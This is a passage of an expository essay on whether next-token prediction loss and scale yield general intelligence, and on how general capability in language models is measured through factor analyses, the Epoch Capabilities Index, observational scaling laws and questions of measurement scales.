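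The mistakes that remain are rare and add little to the average loss. A model may describe someone as alive and, ten sentences later, as dead, or predict that ice cream will melt in a freezer. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argues that the remaining gap between models and people is mostly reasoning, because models have already learned the easy regularities. To predict text about a dinner party where a dozen guests are scheming against one another, a model has to track what each guest knows and wants. He compares these rare mistakes to those in ordinary life, where most people handle nearly all of their decisions equally well, but a single bad one can put someone in prison.

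A model could also lower its loss by memorising. Gwern argues that this works early in training but later takes up too much of the network's capacity. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would need. But there are 810,000 ways to pair two three-digit numbers, and internet text contains many other kinds of arithmetic. With enough data, the simplest way to predict the sums correctly is to use a general method of addition.

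Sutskever made a similar claim in a 2023 interview that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote. He said that to predict the next token well, a model must understand the reality that led to it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the underlying idea the compression hypothesis: a model that does well on unseen text must have found a compact description of the text's regularities, and the most compact description is a simulation of whatever produced them. Some evidence comes from an experiment they cite, in which a network trained on the board game Othello built an internal representation of the board that affected the moves it chose. They conclude that models build something like a simulation at least some of the time, but point out that hardly anyone has studied how the complexity of what a model has learned changes during training.

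Even if reasoning would lower the loss, training might not produce it. Gwern raises this doubt himself. He says the argument always felt to him like a magic trick, because many algorithms can solve any problem in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. Language models might have needed more text than exists, or might have kept absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Gwern changed his mind when he saw what GPT-3 could do.

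### Models that predict better than people

Small language models surpassed people at next-token prediction years ago without reaching human-level intelligence, so human-level prediction is not enough for it. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the next token in passages from the web, one token at a time. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3, and a model with only 125 million parameters did better than every participant. Practice made little difference, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%.

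Accuracy and loss are different measures, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment. They showed 54 people two candidate tokens, asked how likely each was to be the right one, and estimated the human loss from the answers. The estimate is rough, but people again did worse than fairly small models. Shlegeris and colleagues also explain why an earlier, widely cited comparison had put people ahead. That comparison estimated human performance from ratings of how human various sentences seemed, and from a curve extended far beyond the models used to fit it.

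These results pose a problem for Gwern's version of the argument, which treats the remaining gap between models and people at predicting text as a measure of what models still lack. The models of 2022 already predicted ordinary web text better than people do, although they were plainly worse than people at many other things.

The argument can survive in a weaker form. As *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out, models may predict tokens better than people because they store more general knowledge than any person does, and a model with that advantage can still be bad at planning. Shlegeris and colleagues found that the gap between models and people narrowed considerably when they counted only tokens that were whole words, though they weren't sure why.

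A model could have a lower average loss than a person and still reason badly. Suppose one token in a hundred requires reasoning. A person has a loss of 1 nat on those tokens and 2.5 on the rest, while a model has 4 on those tokens and 1.9 on the rest. The person's average loss is 2.49 and the model's is 1.92. Bringing the model's reasoning up to the person's level would lower its average loss by only 0.03.

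So a defender can say that general intelligence arrives at some loss well below human loss. The LessWrong post considers two versions of this claim. In one, a model with loss near the limit would predict so well that people could get any intellectual work out of it with the right prompt. In the other, the model would contain all the parts of a general intelligence, but somebody might then have to extract them. In both versions, human performance no longer indicates the loss at which this should happen.

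### The lookup table and the ladder

The post also describes a method that meets the premises but obviously wouldn't work. Suppose a machine stores all its training text in a table. To make a prediction, it looks up the words so far and gives each possible next word a probability equal to the fraction of times it followed those words in the stored text. If the words so far aren't in the table, it gives every word the same probability. With enough data and storage, this machine's loss on any fixed source of text will get arbitrarily close to the irreducible loss.

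In practice it would never reach that point. In the published Hoffmann fit, the irreducible loss is equivalent to choosing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens at each step. That allows roughly 5 × 10^14 ordinary continuations of twenty tokens, over 300 times the number of tokens in Chinchilla's training data. For forty tokens, the number is above 10^29.

A natural reply is that neural networks reach low losses with the amount of text that exists, so they must be using regularities that a table can't. This is a good reply, but it adds a premise to the argument. The loss must not only approach a low limit but also get close enough to it with a practical amount of data and compute. The Hoffmann formula makes this look difficult, since it implies that cutting the excess loss to a tenth of its present value takes about three million times the compute. The post's author considers it unclear whether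 language models meet this condition.

Researchers estimate the limit itself by finding the level at which the loss curve for existing models would flatten out. If those models could never learn some rare skill, the estimate would include the extra loss from that failure, and nobody could distinguish it from real unpredictability in the text. The two published estimates of the limit already differ by far more than a rare skill is likely to change the loss. A large enough network can in principle represent almost any skill, but whether training would find it is an open question.

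The post argues that people are too quick to assume that a method that has worked so far will go all the way. A ladder's height grows in direct proportion to the material used, but a ladder can't reach the moon. Decision trees can correctly classify 45% of the pictures in a standard image collection, but nobody can get them to 99%. Similarly, the search methods that beat every human at chess could not beat the best Go players.

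Steady improvement on a measure is weak evidence of progress toward a goal when nobody knows how much improvement the goal requires. The comparison with building a ladder to the moon illustrates this, though it is slightly unfair. Everyone knows how far away the moon is and why a ladder that long would collapse, but nobody has a comparable account of where language models must fail.

A related objection is that predicting web text and doing original research are different activities. A commenter on the post replied that the same reasoning would rule out human scientists, because human brains learn from rewards such as food and sex. The author answered that other animals learn from those rewards too and don't do science, so something besides the objective must matter. Both points seem right. An objective that looks unrelated to an ability may still produce it, depending on the system that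 is learning.

### What GPT-3 couldn't do

Much of the post's evidence comes from GPT-3, which could play decent chess but couldn't solve a maze described in words, even one with about five positions. It also failed to reverse long words. The author took this to mean that GPT-3 had memorised many chess positions without learning how to search for solutions. Commenters added that ChatGPT, then a few weeks old, gave wildly wrong answers when asked to multiply 1024 by 2047.

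Reasoning models can now multiply four-digit numbers, reverse long words and solve mazes of that size, so anyone who took the earlier failures as signs of a permanent limit was wrong. But this progress is weak evidence that scale is enough, because developers changed much more than scale. One commenter had already made this point about the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, which came mainly from training on carefully chosen data. The author was willing to count such additions as minor. But it matters a good deal whether they are, because the argument from loss concerns a model trained only to predict.

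The post's criticism about memory has held up better. A language model stops learning when its training ends, and if developers later train it on new material, it tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A commenter suggested that a model could write things down, as people do, and the software around current models often lets them keep notes. Notes help a model look up facts later, but they are a workaround for the problem of learning new skills from experience.

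Sutskever has become more doubtful about scale. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that he didn't believe a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He can still hold that good prediction requires understanding, as long as he thinks current training gets too little understanding out of each token of text.

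### Turning loss into a threshold

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) give a method for putting a number on a "low enough" loss, which they developed at the research organisation Epoch under the name "Direct Approach". They assume that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert. Then they ask how low the loss must be before telling the two apart becomes too hard.

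A hypothetical judge reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The judge starts with even odds. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds of a human author by the ratio of the token's probability in human writing to its probability under the model. If human writers would use the token twice as often as the model, the odds double. An ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities exactly.

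Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each token adds some number of nats of evidence. When a person wrote the text, the average amount added is the excess loss, meaning the model's loss minus that of a perfect predictor. Excess loss can therefore be read as the average evidence per token that distinguishes the model from a person.

Suppose the judge stops at odds of 10 to 1, which takes ln 10, or about 2.3, nats of evidence. With the published Hoffmann constants, Chinchilla has an excess loss of about 0.25 nats per token, so the judge needs 2.3/0.25, or about 9 tokens, which is half a sentence. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data has an excess loss of about 0.12, so the judge needs about 19 tokens. So a hundred times the compute doubles the length of text over which the model can pass.

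No human reader could do this from half a sentence. Barnett and Besiroglu correct for it by dividing the judge's evidence by a "slowdown" factor, so that a reader with a slowdown of 50 needs 50 times as many tokens as the ideal judge. (They show that the result is the same on average if the reader takes in only one-fiftieth of the evidence and uses that part perfectly.)

| Slowdown of the judge | Tokens needed at an excess loss of 0.25 | Tokens needed at an excess loss of 0.12 |
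|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 9 | 19 |
| 10 | 92 | 192 |
| 50 | 460 | 960 |
| 250 | 2,300 | 4,800 |

The remaining question is how much text the model must be able to produce before a reader can tell it from human writing. Barnett and Besiroglu use chess as an example. If a grandmaster needed 250 moves on average to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's, the program would almost certainly be about as good as a grandmaster, because nearly all games end sooner. For AI that could transform the economy, they suggest roughly the length of a scientific paper or a book.

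Barnett and Besiroglu got both numbers for their forecast by averaging guesses from Epoch's staff. The averaged guesses put the slowdown between about 10 and 290 and the required length between about 3,000 and 142,000 tokens, with a 15% chance of a value below each range and a 15% chance of one above it. Barnett and Besiroglu also describe an experiment that could measure the slowdown, in which volunteers would uncover a text word by word until they were 90% sure who wrote it.

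Taking the middle of both ranges gives a slowdown of about 50 and a length of about 21,000 tokens. For the judge to need that many tokens, the excess loss must fall to about 0.005. With the published constants, this would take roughly 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about fifty billion times what Chinchilla used. With the constants from the 2024 refit by Besiroglu et al., it would take about 9 × 10^31 FLOP, over 300 times less. The two curves are hard to tell apart at the scales researchers have tested.

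Barnett and Besiroglu call the estimate highly speculative. Their range for the compute required was so wide that it left a real chance that developers had already used enough, so they had to adjust it because no such AI had appeared. Epoch AI later built an interactive forecasting model on the method and warned that the model's outputs did not represent its builders' overall view of when such AI would arrive.

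### Whether passing as human is the right test

Barnett and Besiroglu present their figure as an upper limit on the compute needed, since a system can be competent without resembling a person. A program that plays Go better than anyone alive may be easy to tell from a human by its moves. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) explains that an AI can program if nobody can tell its code repository from an expert's, but that it could show this ability in other ways too. Developers might therefore reach general intelligence with far less compute than the Direct Approach suggests, for example by training a model to give correct answers rather than human-sounding ones.

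It's less clear that the figure is an upper limit. One difficulty is that researchers measure loss on text that people wrote, while the judge has to recognise text that the model wrote, and a low excess loss doesn't guarantee that the model's text will pass for human. Suppose a model predicts perfectly except that it always gives 1% of its probability to made-up words that no person would use, which adds only 0.01 nats to its loss. On human text, an ideal judge would need about 230 tokens to reach odds of 10 to 1, and by the formula a reader with a slowdown of 50 would need over 11,000. But anyone reading the model's own writing would come across a made-up word after about 100 tokens and know at once that a model wrote it.

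Even text that passes may be weak evidence of abilities it seldom requires. Most writing on the web contains no difficult reasoning, so a model could match a typical web author over 20,000 tokens without having to prove a theorem. Forecasters could look only at scientific papers, but then they would need a scaling law for those papers. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the Hoffmann constants apply only to the kind of model and data used to estimate them.

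A scientific paper also reports work done outside the text. A model might write a convincing account, with plausible measurements, of an experiment that nobody carried out. Barnett and Besiroglu allow their judge any tools and any amount of time, and a judge who could repeat the experiment would catch this. But that judge would be testing much more than the text, and the loss on the text would no longer determine how long the judge took.

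### Making the claim testable

The Direct Approach tries to get around a more basic objection, that no law governs which abilities appear. Larger models have so far kept gaining abilities, but sceptics say no known regularity guarantees that this will continue. If models mainly learn tasks represented in their training text, the gains should shrink once the text covers nearly all the tasks it ever will.

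Downstream scaling laws don't show whether falling loss will lead to general intelligence, because researchers can only fit them to tasks they already have, and the claim about general intelligence depends on abilities that no model has yet shown.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the strong scaling hypothesis unfalsifiable because it doesn't say which abilities will emerge or when. If an ability appears, supporters can count it as a success, and if it doesn't, they can say the models are still too small. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin contrast this with cognitive science, where some researchers also describe abilities as emergent but try to explain abilities that people are known to have. Gwern acknowledged the same gap in 2020, when he wrote about GPT-3 that he knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively when its abilities would appear or who knew what a larger model would learn.

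People can correct this fault by stating the hypothesis more precisely. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask supporters to predict exact abilities in advance, and recommend that researchers register their predictions and methods before running the tests. Gwern's essay comes close to this, with a prediction that names a test and a scale and so could turn out to be false. He extended the published curves by eye and estimated that models would master WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, by the time they had 10 trillion parameters.

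Patel (2023) wrote in *Will scaling work?* that if scaling kept working, there was reason to expect AI that could automate most cognitive labour by 2040 or much sooner. If this prediction failed, the failure would be hard to interpret, because someone could always say that developers had stopped scaling. Success would be nearly as hard to interpret, because methods will have changed many times by 2040. A fair test of the claim that scale is enough would specify the ability, the amount of compute and the training method, and would rule out practice on the test itself. A test for general intelligence would also have to cover abilities so varied that several unrelated skills could not account for success.

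## Whether general capability is one ability

High scores on many different tests would be better evidence of general intelligence if they came from one underlying ability. Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others, which seems to favour a single ability. Psychologists found the same pattern in people over a century ago and still disagree about its cause.

### The general factor in people

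In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, even very different ones. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to be better at spatial puzzles. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different cognitive tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. A single statistical dimension, which psychologists call the general factor or g, accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in scores (their spread around the average).

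*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern in test scores, from psychological g, a real capacity that would explain the pattern, perhaps the speed or efficiency of the brain. The evidence for the pattern is strong. General factors from separately constructed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and g predicts success at school and at work.

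But this pattern can arise without a single cause. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed that test scores correlate because the tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes. Suppose there are 100 independent, equally important processes, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests then share about 25 processes, so their scores correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5, even though there is no general ability in this example. That is close to the figure for real tests. Another theory, mutualism, holds that abilities correlate because each helps the others develop.

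### How to extract a factor

Principal component analysis is the simpler of the two usual methods. The researcher first rescales the tests so that their scores all have the same variance. The first component is the weighted sum of the tests that varies most across test-takers. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first component weights them equally and accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55%, of the variance. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would account for 10%.

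Factor analysis models each score as a loading multiplied by a shared factor, plus a remainder that is specific to that test and includes measurement error. The researcher chooses the loadings that best reproduce the correlations. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so in the same example every loading is about 0.71 and the factor accounts for 50% of the variance. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not quite comparable.

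Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. They repeat the calculation on random data of the same shape and keep only the factors that are larger than those the random data produces.

Both methods describe differences between test-takers. If everyone were equally good at recognising faces, that skill would not show up in any factor, however important it was. So a factor analysis of many models can't show how many abilities any one of them has.

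### One factor or several

Researchers apply these methods to AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Nearly all the correlations between benchmarks are positive. Epoch AI measured how closely pairs of benchmarks agree on the order of the models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two sets of mathematics problems, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) covers 84 models and reports that 131 of 133 benchmarks correlate positively with the leading component.

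A single dimension usually accounts for much of the variance in models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first principal component accounts for about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it is roughly an average of the benchmark scores.

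The second component in that analysis is barely larger than chance would produce. It gives positive weight to benchmarks that have a model act as an agent, for instance by operating a computer, and negative weight to vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

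Other analyses differ on the number of large factors. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports that Ilić's original 2023 analysis found one factor that explained 85% of performance on two leaderboards. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks.

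| Factor | Share of variance | Correlation with model size (logarithm) | Correlation with instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 33% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Language modelling | 31% | 0.49 | −0.50 |
| Reasoning | 17% | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The language-modelling factor comes mainly from tests of how well a model predicts ordinary text, which is what the loss measures. Its correlation with the reasoning factor is only 0.22, and the confidence interval includes zero. This figure understates the relation between low loss and reasoning ability, because instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) is associated with worse text prediction and better reasoning. The published correlations imply a value of about 0.57 when instruction tuning is held constant.

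Burnell and colleagues' three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as they expected with so few language models, but a second method grouped the tasks in much the same way. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements mainly to changes in the models researchers test and to benchmark sets too narrow to cover every kind of task.

The number of abilities found also depends on the method. Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, so if several real abilities are correlated, the first component captures much of what they share. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) lets the abilities correlate and settles on four dimensions, with correlations above 0.5 between several of them. One general factor and four correlated abilities can therefore both describe much the same scores.

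### Ability and achievement

In the later, joint study, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. They had started with 3,862 models but removed most of them because near-copies could inflate the correlations. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, well above the figures for people. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors beneath it, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

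The stronger factor doesn't show that models are more general than people, because the two groups took different tests. The models' tests had a median of 300 questions, so chance affected the scores less. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The models' tests were also more alike than those psychologists give to people, and none covered spatial ability. For that reason, Ilić and Gignac avoided the term "artificial general intelligence".

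They also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence. They define intelligence as the ability to solve novel problems, and achievement as expertise gained through training. When IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman objected that its makers had designed it for that show. He proposed that experts write new intelligence tests, and that the machine take them without any data or algorithms added for the purpose. Language models partly meet this condition, because their developers aren't supposed to train them on the benchmarks. But correlated scores can't distinguish intelligence from achievement, since pupils at a school that teaches every subject well will also outscore pupils at a worse school in every subject.

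The general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. It rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, paused, and then rose slowly up to 80 billion. Part of this flattening comes from the scale of the graph. Going from 0.1 to 10 billion parameters makes a model a hundred times larger, while going from 10 to 80 billion makes it only eight times larger, so the curve would flatten even if every doubling brought the same gain. Ilić and Gignac also point to Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that model size and training data should grow together. For the narrower knowledge-and-reading factor, extra parameters made essentially no difference above 45 billion.

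### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known single number for general capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as capability increases. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

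In the published fit, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts scores of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5. With a slope of 6, it predicts 8% and 98%. The steeper benchmark separates these two models very well, but it would hardly distinguish GPT-5 from a more capable model.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Fewer than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score. The method can still compare an old model tested only on easy benchmarks with a new one tested only on hard benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both, since their scores can be used to estimate how much harder the hard benchmarks are.

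The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 1 to every C and D leaves every prediction the same, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. For the public index, Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's capabilities, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge isn't true. The index itself is therefore no evidence for a single ability. How well the formula fits is better evidence, because it would make large errors if the benchmarks were unrelated. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains 81% of the variation on average.

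The remaining errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google aim at different skills. A highly specialised model may even have a low ECI despite excelling in its field.

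### Scaling laws from published models

Ruan and colleagues connect general capability to compute. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. A family is a set of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The first principal component of the scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three for about 97%. The first component was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming.

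Within each family, the components rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S = θ·log(compute) + ν

S is a model's score on a component, and θ and ν are constants for the family. For the first component, the line explained over 90% of the variation. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. If a model trained with 10^22 FLOP matches a Llama 2 model trained with 10^23, Ruan and colleagues count it as having 10^23 "Llama-2-equivalent" FLOP, which puts all the families on one axis.

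They then assume that performance on any other task is an S-shaped function of the components, and that this function is the same for every model family. They can fit this "observational scaling law" to dozens of published models without training new ones.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting curves to weaker models and using them to predict the performance of stronger ones. They usually split the models at the compute of the smallest Llama 2 model, which left 47 for fitting and 30 for testing. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, curves fitted to models that performed poorly predicted the improvement in stronger models. Curves based on compute alone predicted it much less accurately. Ruan and colleagues also published their curves in advance and, four months later, found that they predicted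 the performance of 20 newer models well, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

The method also predicted the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. On two collections of agent tasks, it predicted GPT-4's performance from that of weaker models, and the predictions relied heavily on programming ability. But the test set for one collection contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the test set for the other contained only GPT-4.

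These predictions also use the stronger model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, so that model must already exist. Predicting how GPT-4 will do as an agent, for example, requires its scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Forecasting a model that hasn't been built also requires the other equation, which holds only if the developer trains the new model the same way as the rest of its family.

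Better training methods in later years can't be the main explanation for the general component found within model families, because the models in a family share a training method and usually appear at about the same time. More compute raises scores on many benchmarks at once, but it could do so through one ability or through many separate skills that all benefit from scale.

### Correlation without a common ability

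Suppose two skills are unrelated, but developers improve both every year. A model's score on each skill is the sum of a part that depends only on its release date, with a variance of 4 across all models, and a part specific to that skill, with a variance of 1. Each score then has a variance of 5, of which the two skills share 4, so they correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. Among models released at the same time, the shared part is constant and the correlation is 0.

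With ten such skills, the first principal component would account for (1 + 9 × 0.8)/10, or 82%, of the variance and would give every skill the same positive weight. Ruan and colleagues found a similar percentage in real models, but the skills in this example have no common ability behind them. Epoch AI warns that benchmark results that span many years will be highly correlated for this reason. A model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test.

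Krakauer checked how much of the general factor comes from release dates, using 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. Subtracting each benchmark's linear trend over time lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. In the invented case, the correlation would have dropped to zero. Release dates therefore probably explain only a small part of the pattern, although 19 models is a small sample and progress may not be linear.

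Models released at the same time still differ in size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for scale. Psychologists designed factor analysis for people, who have nothing like a parameter count, so Kearns adds size to the statistical model. In this version, size affects a set of capabilities, which determine the scores with some measurement error. On data from a public leaderboard, this removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting better than observational scaling laws did.

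Removing the effect of size makes sense for finding out whether models of the same size differ along one dimension or several. But finding out whether scale improves everything requires keeping that effect, because the shared improvement is the evidence.

Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised. In his data, the first component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived, but the later figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. He also finds mostly negative correlations between benchmarks after subtracting the first component, but the subtraction itself largely produces them. The component is close to a plain average of the five scores, and what is left after subtracting an average must add up to zero. This forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, and Krakauer's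 average is −0.24. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Scores on hard mathematics still correlate with scores on hard science questions, and scores on school arithmetic with scores on short programming exercises.

### People on the models' scale

If the ECI's axis measured general intelligence, it should be possible to place people on it. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* describes an attempt to do this by treating groups of people as additional models. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people ranked above subject-matter experts in capability.

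This happened because tests that are easy for people are often hard for models. On SimpleBench, which consists of common-sense puzzles, nine people without special training averaged 84%. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, people with doctoral training in other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Models have often done better on the science than on the puzzles. The formula bases a benchmark's difficulty on models' scores, so the common-sense puzzles count as difficult and average people get a lot of credit for solving them.

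Part of the anomaly comes from missing data, because researchers rarely give experts the easy tests or average people the hard ones. When the Lab filled some gaps by assuming that experts would score 100% on tests where average people exceed 90%, most expert groups moved back above average people. Removing eight of the benchmarks that are easy for people also restored the expected order. The resulting scale has a slightly different zero from the original. On it, average people score 0.55, skilled non-specialists 1.54, experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53. Most of these groups have only two to four scores each.

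The scale leaves out tests that don't fit it, so it now covers mainly technical and scientific questions. The Lab sees a scale with several axes as the natural next step, and Epoch AI already publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. A single axis describes models fairly well because they have tended to improve at the same things in a similar order. People acquire their abilities in a different order, so the same axis describes them badly.

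### Deep and contingent explanations

The post on Claudiness offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many independent abilities that developers have to improve separately. Benchmark scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work to build them.

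The early success of language models favours the view that general capability is a single ability. Training on largely unselected web text produced models that beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Scores on different benchmarks also rise together as a developer enlarges the models in a family, even though the developer doesn't work on each benchmark separately. But web text contains practice for many skills, and a larger model might learn more of them separately. Its scores would then rise together without a single ability behind them, and it would have no particular advantage on tasks that the text didn't cover.

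The post's author leans slightly toward the contingent explanation and gives the example of AlphaGo, an earlier AI that played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Claudiness is a smaller sign of the same thing, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and the resulting models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. The author sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries, though even this isn't conclusive, because training on one industry's tasks might also help with others.

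A better test would be to find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure no model has practised it, and see whether scores on it follow the general component, as the deep explanation predicts. But outsiders don't know what developers trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. New benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the sample against the deep explanation.

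The test also requires a benchmark that measures what its name suggests, a property psychologists call construct validity. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which Bean and colleagues found pervasive failures of construct validity. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends an approach from the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, in which researchers state how the ability should relate to other abilities, then check whether the scores correlate as predicted. For AI models, a positive correlation alone is very weak support, since almost every benchmark correlates positively with almost every other. A new reasoning test should correlate more strongly with other reasoning tests than with knowledge tests, even those that share its format.

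*AGC-Bench* (2026) applies a similar check to creativity. Across 83 models, one factor accounts for 81.5% of the variance in creativity scores from six domains. After removing the part that fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) could predict, a single factor still accounts for 76.8%. If fluid reasoning were the only general ability and the test measured it perfectly, what remained of the scores should have been unrelated across domains. This suggests a second broad ability, though the remaining factor could also reflect general ability that the fluid reasoning test failed to capture.

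For a developer, the two worlds differ mainly in cost. In a deep world, improving the underlying ability also improves performance on tasks nobody has thought to train for. In a contingent world, models could still improve at nearly everything, but developers would have to find training data for each new ability and pay for the compute to train on it.

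## What the numbers for capability measure

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice its earlier pace. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the speed-up since October 2025 was a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. The figure also depends on the assumption that a one-point gain represents the same amount of improvement anywhere on the index.

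### Order, intervals and ratios

Someone who tests three baths by hand can rank them from coolest to hottest. This ranking is an ordinal scale, which doesn't show whether the middle bath is closer in temperature to the coolest or the hottest. Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal changes in temperature, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30. But water at 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as water at 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero. In kelvins, the two temperatures are about 293 and 283, so the warmer water is about 3.5% hotter.

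Progress accelerates if this year's gain is larger than last year's, and returns diminish if each extra unit of compute brings a smaller gain than the one before. Both definitions compare differences, so they need at least an interval scale. Suppose four models released a year apart get the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 on an ordinal scale. Relabelling them 1, 4, 9 and 16, or 1, 1.4, 1.7 and 2, keeps the order, so the same progress could be described as steady, accelerating or slowing down, depending on the labels.

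Exponential growth strictly means multiplying by the same factor in each period, which requires a ratio scale. If the values are 1, 2, 4 and 8, moving the zero down by ten turns them into 11, 12, 14 and 18, which no longer double. The gains between successive values still double, so an interval scale can support the weaker claim that the gains grow exponentially.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability, on which equal differences in score mean equal differences in ability. Such a scale requires a test score to reflect almost exactly what the test measures, such as skill at answering maths questions, and that skill to reflect almost exactly what people care about, such as mathematical ability. If both relations are good but less exact, the better mathematician will still usually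 score higher. Sprinting has a suitable scale, so we can say that someone who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. In football, people can agree that one player is better than another, but no test of running or ball control shows whether he is twice as good.

### Benchmark scores, the ECI and loss

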